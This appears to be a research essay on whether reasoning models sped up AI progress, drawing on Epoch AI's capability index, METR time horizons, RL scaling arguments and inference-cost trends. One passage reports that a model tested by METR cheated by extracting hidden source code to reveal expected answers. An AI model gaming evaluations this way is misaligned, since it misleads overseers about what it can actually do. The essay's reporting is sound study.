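Learning from a stronger model can clearly add ability. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on chains of thought written by R1. Yue and colleagues tested one of them, with seven billion parameters, and found that its coverage was well above the original model's, whether it had few attempts or many. But a weaker model catching up with a stronger one doesn't show that the stronger model's own successor would go further. The smaller model also learned to write long chains of thought like R1's, so it still has to reason at length before it answers. After training, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero's network could pick good moves without any search.

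### Answering without written reasoning

If developers were distilling long reasoning into their models' immediate answers, the models should be getting better at problems they have to answer at once. Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) with 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The 21 models had to reply with only a number. The table gives some of their scores, with each company's models in order of release.

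| Company | Share of problems solved with an immediate answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 16.6%; GPT-4o: 19.2%; GPT-5.1: 20.9%; GPT-5.2: 27.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 19.2%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 23.3%; Claude Opus 4: 37.0%; Claude Opus 4.5: 45.2% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39.4%; Gemini 3 Pro: 47.1% |

OpenAI's score rose by only about four points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, although the company developed all its early reasoning models in between. Very little of what those models could work out in writing seems to have improved the answers given immediately. Anthropic's score more than doubled, which fits distillation better, but larger networks or better pre-training text could have had the same effect. Even Opus 4.5 solved twice as many problems (90.6%) when it could reason first.

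In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt converted such scores into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical AIME participant would need. Greenblatt finds them roughly reasonable but would prefer to time real people.

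METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on its own tasks, where models can write out their reasoning. That rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, compared with 2.5 for the nine-month doubling time without written reasoning. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but immediate answers are evidently improving fast without catching up. If the nine-month trend continued from late 2025, models would not be able to solve hour-long mathematics problems without written reasoning until about the end of 2028.

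Immediate answers can also involve more computation than they appear to. When Greenblatt added a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after each problem, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem five times helped about as much. The model seems to use the extra tokens to do more unwritten calculations in parallel. But the extra tokens don't add layers to the network, so they can't lengthen the sequence of steps it can complete before answering.

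Distillation can teach a model which approach to try first, but it can't fit a long calculation into a single pass when every step needs the previous result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) asked models to look up and add a series of numbers. Without a chain of thought, even a model with about a trillion parameters could not reach 80% accuracy with more than six numbers, and writing out the steps helped a great deal. AlphaGo Zero may have met a similar difficulty with ladders, which are forced captures that can run across the whole board. Human players learn ladders in their first lessons and can follow them one move at a time, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

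## Did the reasoning models bring a jump in progress?

OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and programming, and AI has improved faster since o1's release in September 2024. Whether this was a jump depends on whether the word means several years' worth of progress in one release or a permanently faster rate of progress. Suppose a score has been rising by 6 points a year. A release that adds 18 points at once brings three years of progress, even if the score then goes back to gaining 6 a year. If the score instead starts gaining 14 points a year, without the sudden increase, it catches up with the first case after a little over two years and then moves well ahead.

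The record so far looks like a step worth roughly a year of earlier progress, followed by growth at about twice the old rate.

### What o1 and o3 scored

OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, three months after it announced o1. The table compares both with GPT-4o, using the scores OpenAI published at the time.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 12% | 74% | 97% |
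| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 51% | 77% | 88% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, as a rating) | 808 | 1,673 | 2,727 |

According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, o3's Codeforces rating would have made it the 175th best competitive programmer in the world.

Percentages can mislead about the size of such gains, because a score moves fastest in the middle of its range. In one of its indexes, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a model of ability θ the following chance of solving a problem of difficulty b:

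1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, raising θ from −2 to 1 lifts the score from 12% to 73%, but raising it by another 3 lifts the score only to 98%. These figures are close to the AIME scores in the table, so o3 may have improved on o1 nearly as much as o1 improved on GPT-4o. The Codeforces ratings, which aren't capped at 100%, support this. They rose by 865 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by 1,054 from o1 to o3.

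The most dramatic result came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. GPT-4o had scored 5%. o3 scored 76% at a lower setting and 88% at its highest, compared with 75% for the average person recruited online. The highest setting used 172 times as much compute as the lower one to gain 12 points, or only about five points for each tenfold increase. Compute per puzzle varied by a factor of about 10,000 between the smallest o1 runs and the largest o3 runs.

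At first, o3's highest setting seemed to cost about $3,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the test, later raised its estimate to perhaps $30,000. The result showed that the method could solve these puzzles if cost hardly mattered, but few customers could have used o3 that way.

### A step worth about a year

Epoch AI also combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the best models without long reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the best reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

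The reasoning models brought a real step forward, but not several years of progress in one release. When OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, an early version of o1, the second line was already 4.7 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. The full o1, released that December, was 8.4 points above the old trend, or about sixteen months ahead.

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company trained R1 from the same pre-trained model as its ordinary chatbot, DeepSeek-V3. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate. This gain reflects both reinforcement learning and longer answers. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models do better partly because they reason for longer.

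By June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, the reasoning line was about 18 points above the old trend's projection. The initial step accounts for fewer than 5 of those points, and nearly two years of faster growth account for the rest.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report supports both parts of this description. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later results. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact shape of the trend remains uncertain.

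An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also found that progress had nearly doubled, from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year, but it dated the change to 8 April 2024, five months before o1. The 90% interval for that date ended in August 2024, also before o1. This seems to count against reasoning models as the cause, but the analysis used two lines that had to meet, so it could not represent a sudden step. A step in late 2024 would have moved the meeting point to an earlier date. The two separate lines from September 2026 show this effect. If extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model.

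### METR's time horizons

To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 0.8, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 21 minutes.

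METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a model doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its time horizon. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table also includes a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

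| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
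| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon has recently grown faster than its long-run rate of doubling about every seven months. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it would grow about sevenfold and seventeenfold in a year, respectively.

Neither period begins with o1, but METR's older estimates cover more of the 2024 models and allow a rough comparison. From GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the horizon doubled about every 260 days. From o1-preview to Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 120 days. Each figure depends on only two models, but their ratio agrees with Epoch AI's finding that the slope became two to three times as steep.

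At first, however, there was hardly any jump. o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, compared with 19 for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024. In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Sonnet that reached 30 minutes without long reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 had a horizon of 18 minutes and R1 had a horizon of 27, a gain equal to less than four months of progress at the long-run rate. Reasoning models were much better at exam questions from the beginning but took longer to show a large advantage at software work with many steps.

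Greenblatt had thought it quite possible that the horizon would rise suddenly in 2025, perhaps to eight hours by August, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than before but without "any very large jumps". GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a horizon of two to four hours.

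The doubling times may understate how much progress accelerated. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models before o1 took 2023 and most of 2024 to make the easier increase, while their successors made the harder one in about thirteen months.

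### How far to trust the newest figures

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A consistent error would multiply every horizon by the same amount and leave the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grew with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which could cause such an error.

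METR also has few tasks long enough for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

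Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating attempts.

METR's latest results no longer depend on a single number. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance at speeding up the training of a small language model. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on a broader set of tests, with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warned that these abilities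 were also becoming harder to measure.

### A one-time lift or a lasting acceleration?

People can look at the same rising line and disagree about what comes next, because a temporary speedup looks the same as a lasting one at first. A new method can produce several years of fast growth while companies learn to use it, after which growth returns to its old rate.

Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the acceleration is temporary. Companies have been expanding methods that are expensive to scale, but they started from a very low base. Suppose reinforcement learning begins at 1% of the compute that a company uses for pre-training. The company can increase it a hundredfold, perhaps within two years, before the two are equal. After that, every tenfold increase requires a much larger total budget, so progress should slow. Popst also points out that the ECI accelerated at least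 18 months before AI became much help to researchers writing code, so AI speeding up its own development can't explain the change in 2024.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR staff spent months studying progress inside Anthropic, with access to confidential information. They concluded that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration.

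The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the published graph can fit more than one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it as a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay thinks METR had good grounds for rejecting a jump alone, but that its data fit a jump followed by a steeper slope quite well.

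Public models had not shown a second acceleration by August 2026. Epoch AI found that a straight line described the best ECI scores from September 2024 to June 2026. The strongest models of the following two months, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about two points below that line, well within normal scatter. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been further ahead, or its pace may not be typical of the industry.

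Future ECI scores should eventually show whether the first acceleration was temporary. If the faster trend holds, the best model should score about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.4. If progress fell back to the old rate after Fable 5, the best model would score about 166.1, just below the interval. A single low score could be due to chance, so it would take several more releases to be confident of a slowdown.

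Researchers could tell the explanations apart sooner with other measurements. If companies published how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, outsiders could see whether gains persist once that compute stops growing faster than everything else. Testing old and new models with the same number of tokens would show how much progress depends on longer answers. Tests that developers have not trained for would also help, because a lasting acceleration in general ability should appear on them too.

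### Where progress was uneven

WeirdML, one of Epoch AI's four measures, is a test of that last kind. It gives a model unusual machine-learning problems, five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not concentrated on work under such tight limits, but it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, which may be too few to reveal a change. The three measures that accelerated rely mostly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning.

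METR's original tasks have the same bias. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that only 14 of them fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for recent models. Most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning tasks, which companies were deliberately training their models to do. Solving one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

METR's new tests include work that requires judgement. In one, models design an evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers judge whether it would be good. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the designs were improving. METR rated the best recent ones, including those by Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another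 test, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Models can be behind on tasks that require judgement and still be improving quickly at them. METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, though time horizons are much longer in some than in others. If judgement tasks follow a similar curve from a lower starting point, models will reach the same horizons on them, but later. Matt Putz of METR expects trends for these tasks to remain hard to establish, because people have to score them and can disagree about the result.

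Evidence from ordinary work inside AI companies gives less support to the acceleration view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the companies' data on their employees' tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. That period is short, and the tasks employees choose to hand over may be harder than average, but a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to be explained by noise in METR's measurements.

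In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest ECI scores of any model. The index may correctly show that these models are far better than GPT-4o without showing how close they are to replacing a colleague.

### How forecasts moved

o3's scores changed public forecasts less than the headlines might suggest. Ryan Kidd, who wrote *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, noted in January 2025 that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its date for "strong AGI" forward by about a year, to mid-2031. That forecast had been moving between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so this was within its usual range. The betting site Manifold also moved by a year, from 2030 to 2029. Kidd suggested that forecasters might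 already have expected something like o3, since chains of thought were not new.

Forecasters who follow METR's measurements later made larger changes to their forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. In early March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative, although she did not take the exact figure literally.

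METR's study of Anthropic changed opinions again in November. Mowshowitz wrote that it had persuaded many people to expect advanced AI sooner, and that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. Two weeks later, Naam argued that such extrapolations were badly wrong, using the comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

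## How much of the progress comes from longer thinking, and can it be paid for?

A developer pays for training once, but a long chain of thought costs money every time a model writes one. If training costs $100 million and the model answers ten billion questions, training adds one cent to each answer. If the answers become 30 times as long, each one costs about 30 times as much, however many the company sells. Whether the faster trend continues therefore depends partly on how much of it came from longer thinking rather than better training. Ord has argued since 2025 that most of it came from longer thinking, and that companies will struggle to pay for much more. Epoch AI agrees with much of this but thinks the costs fall too fast to be a lasting burden.

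### What longer thinking added to one model

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the Sonnet of October 2024, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic scale, and found a nearly straight line. He used this line to estimate the score it would get with as many tokens as the older model used. Any lead over the older model at that number of tokens comes from training alone, and the rest of the gain comes from longer thinking.

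| Test | Gain at the same length, in points | Further gain from longer thinking, in points | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (imitation AIME exams) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer chains used up to 30 times as many tokens. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training, because the new model beat the old one even with its thinking switched off. But even then, the new model produced about twice as much text as the old one, so they attributed some of the gain from longer thinking to training.

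Ord's shares measure how much of the improvement customers have to pay for again with every answer. They don't measure how well the older model would have done with 30 times as many tokens, and it might not have done much better than before. Ord agrees that the reasoning model could use long chains only because RL had taught it how, so most of the gain needed both RL and long chains.

### Two slopes from OpenAI's charts

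The comparison covers only the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines the effect of further RL using two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot scores on the AIME mathematics exam against compute on a logarithmic scale. Scores rose from about 20% to 80% with roughly 100 times as much inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with roughly 100 times as much RL compute.

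Inference compute therefore added about 30 points per tenfold increase, and RL compute added about half as many. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Going from 20% to 80% would take four orders of magnitude of RL compute, or 10,000 times as much. In general, multiplying inference compute by r is worth as much as multiplying RL compute by

r²

so three times as much thinking does about as much for the score as ten times as much RL.

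A chart from o3's launch supports the estimate. As RL compute grew by four orders of magnitude, scores on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, nearly the same slope. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not said how much it used.

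Ord then asks how much RL would equal one step in the GPT series, each of which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. He takes such a step to be worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute, which gives

1,000² = 1,000,000

times as much RL compute. This is the least secure part of the argument, because squaring magnifies any error in the exchange rate. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, a hundredfold increase in training is worth only 225 times as much search, and the answer drops to about 50,000. Epoch AI's range for step-by-step reasoning, 100 to 1,000 times, gives anything from 10,000 to a million.

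### Why the first increases were cheap

Even if RL scales this badly, companies could gain so much from it because they began at the low starting point that Popst described. The table shows how total training compute grows when a company multiplies RL compute by ten and keeps pre-training compute the same.

| RL compute before, relative to pre-training | RL compute after | Growth in total training compute |
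|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that it had already reached the third row, with as much compute going to RL as to pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. By his estimate, companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the total cost. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 chips, and would need about a million data centres of that size.

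That is out of reach for now, but training compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a millionfold increase would take between eight and nine years, and a 10,000-fold increase less than six. Ord has also become slightly less pessimistic about the near future. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, he expected cheap growth to end after one more tenfold increase, but his paper the next month allows for a factor of 10 or 100.

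### How much a model can learn from each token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord offers an explanation for the poor returns. In pre-training, a model predicts each token and immediately receives the correct one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each correct token can provide at most about 16 bits of information. Later in training, the context makes most tokens fairly predictable, so each provides closer to 3 bits.

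In RL on problems with checkable answers, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 when p is 99%. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, so it could learn less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For an agent that writes a million tokens on a long software task, the limit is a millionth of a bit. Compared with 3 bits, that is a reduction by a factor of 30,000 in one case and three million in the other.

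Ord warns that these are upper limits and that bits differ in value. Knowing whether a proof worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or a fail.

A reader found a more serious gap between this argument and the charts. Suppose RL simply needs 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to teach the same thing. If pre-training follows s = a + b log₁₀ C, RL would follow

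s = a + b log₁₀(C / 10,000) = a − 4b + b log₁₀ C

The whole line is lower but just as steep, whereas the charts seem to show a shallower line. Ord accepted the point. Attempts get longer during training, which may partly explain the shallower slope. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to 9,000. The compute needed for n steps then grows as n², so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope. The reader guessed that RL would eventually need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much compute, rather than a million times as much, to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Developers may be able to make the line steeper by keeping attempts short.

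Ord expects the shortage of information to make progress narrower too. Pre-training taught models about fashion and the Ming dynasty along with programming, but RL mostly teaches what developers choose to train. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse, so gains in mathematics did not reliably predict gains elsewhere.

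### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but finds the slopes less convincing because the o1 charts have few points and no numbers on their compute axes. Ord's November paper had already partly addressed this by reproducing a later version of the charts that marks relative compute and confirms the hundredfold range. Still, the slopes describe one company's early models on one kind of test, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the absolute amounts of compute.

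Epoch AI also expects better RL methods to have improved the returns since o1. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute when it was a small part of the budget. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, show how much the method can matter. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to compare training recipes, and fitted each with an S-shaped curve:

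R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the initial success rate and A is its ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises. Their best recipe combined existing techniques and, by Epoch AI's reading, rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If OpenAI could double the slope Ord measured, going from 20% to 80% on AIME would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times. The experiments were far smaller than the training of o1 or o3, so they show that a large improvement is possible but not that OpenAI achieved it.

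The same curve flattens as compute grows. If B is 1, a company that has made half of the possible gain reaches 91% of it with ten times as much compute, and the next tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. More compute can't raise the ceiling, but a better recipe sometimes can. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer.

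### The price of a fixed ability

Epoch AI also replies that high costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at a high reasoning setting to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at a low setting to reach the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is still a rate of a little over fivefold a year.

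Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. It falls because developers train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones (distillation), teach models to reason more concisely, and run them more efficiently on better chips. At the faster rate, a job that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI doubts that this can go on indefinitely, since very small models may never make good general agents. Tests may also overstate the abilities of distilled models, which tend to be more brittle on other tasks.

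In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of running language models on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 on AIME. They found a similar fall on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, but had so little data that the price may not have fallen. Over the same period, the price of running the best model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, depending on the test.

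Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen if nobody had spent more per test. On GPQA Diamond, progress would have been about half as fast. On AIME and SWE-bench, the difference was much smaller, perhaps because RL had improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of using the models. The smaller difference counts against Ord's claim that RL helps mainly through longer thinking, since companies used RL most in these two subjects. But the evidence is weak because only five record-setting models were available for each of those two tests.

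Falling prices for old abilities and rising prices for new ones can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose a new ability costs 30 times what customers will pay. If its price falls 5 to 10 times a year, they wait between a year and a half and two years. Now suppose the launch price of the best model also rises g times a year, while the price of any fixed ability falls k times a year and customers' budgets stay the same. For each year that the best models advance, affordable ones need

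1 + log g / log k

years to catch up. With g = 3 and k = 10, this is about 1.5 years, so affordable AI improves at two-thirds of the speed of the best AI. With g = 18 and k = 5, it improves at about a third of the speed. No single ability stays expensive for long, as Epoch AI argues, yet practical use could still fall further and further behind the records, as Ord expects.

### Bigger bills or bigger jobs?

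Customers will pay more for a bigger job, so their budgets may not stay the same. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* therefore looks at a model's cost for each hour a human would need to do the same work. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human two hours, and such a task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10.

Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending. For each model, he found the point with the lowest hourly cost and a later point where spending 10% more lengthened the horizon by only 1%. The lowest hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near its limit, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more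 per hour. Ord called this only moderate evidence, since the chart covered few models and METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, an unusually expensive model.

Greenblatt distinguishes two reasons why the bill for running a model can rise. The model may be doing a larger job, for which a person would also charge more, or its compute may cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same job.

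| Model | Task length for a person | Person's cost | Model's cost | Model's cost as a share of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| New model | 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| Old model, thinking much longer | 2 hours | $200 | $80 | 40% |

The new model's bill is eight times as high, but it is still the same share of what a person would cost, and at that rate a later model could do a 64-hour task for $320. The old model has doubled its horizon but lost most of its price advantage. If its cost relative to a person's grows by another factor of two and a half, the two will cost the same. Greenblatt suspects that most progress on software tasks in 2025 came from models doing longer tasks at the same relative cost, although progress on long mathematical reasoning probably depended more on increasing that cost.

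A later recalculation from METR's token counts supports Greenblatt. On tasks near each model's horizon, successful runs by the best models typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share had not risen from one model to the next. Horizons also grew almost as fast when the calculation capped model spending at 1/32 of the human cost.

The recalculation also suggests that Ord's hourly costs were much too high. METR's chart applies the same spending limit to tasks of every length, and a model's horizon keeps growing as long as raising that limit lets it finish some very long tasks. So Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of less than two hours. When GPT-5 succeeded at a task of one to two hours, the cost was typically only $1.29.

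The 3% figure is probably too low for ordinary work, because models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length. If half the attempts fail, failures cost as much as successes, and someone can recognise the failures for free, each success costs 6% of what a person would cost. Checking is rarely free, and many real jobs begin with finding out what the customer wants, whereas METR's tasks mostly specify this in advance. Still, at 6% a company could spend about 17 times as much before a person became cheaper. In software at least, the available evidence favours Greenblatt's account over Ord's.

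Ord's worry about cost is more convincing for consumers than for businesses. Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI, and he doubts that most would soon pay more than $10 a day. That leaves room for one tenfold increase in the cost of each query. After that, companies can lengthen the thinking only as fast as it gets cheaper. Businesses might pay far more for a model that can finish a week's work, but someone who only wants a recipe doesn't need that much work done.

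### The forecasts so far

In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Josh You estimated in 2025 how long compute for reinforcement learning (RL) could keep growing at the pace set by o1 and o3, about tenfold every few months. Epoch AI had put DeepSeek-R1's RL at about 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. Tenfold growth every four months would close that gap in about nine months. Josh You therefore expected RL to catch up with total training compute within perhaps a year, after which it could grow only about fourfold a year and progress might slow.

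Estimates of how much compute RL used at the start differ. Epoch AI puts it at about 20% of the compute DeepSeek used for pre-training, while Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1-Zero, an earlier version, at 3.75%. xAI's chart suggests that at least one company reached the limit about as soon as You expected. There is less evidence that progress has slowed. In January 2026, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) still attributed major gains to growing RL compute in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its capabilities index were still rising in a straight line as of November, at 14 points a year.

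You had allowed for this, noting that better data and methods might have caused most of the progress all along. RL compute may also have kept growing quickly at companies that started with less of it than xAI, but those companies don't publish the figures that would show whether it did.

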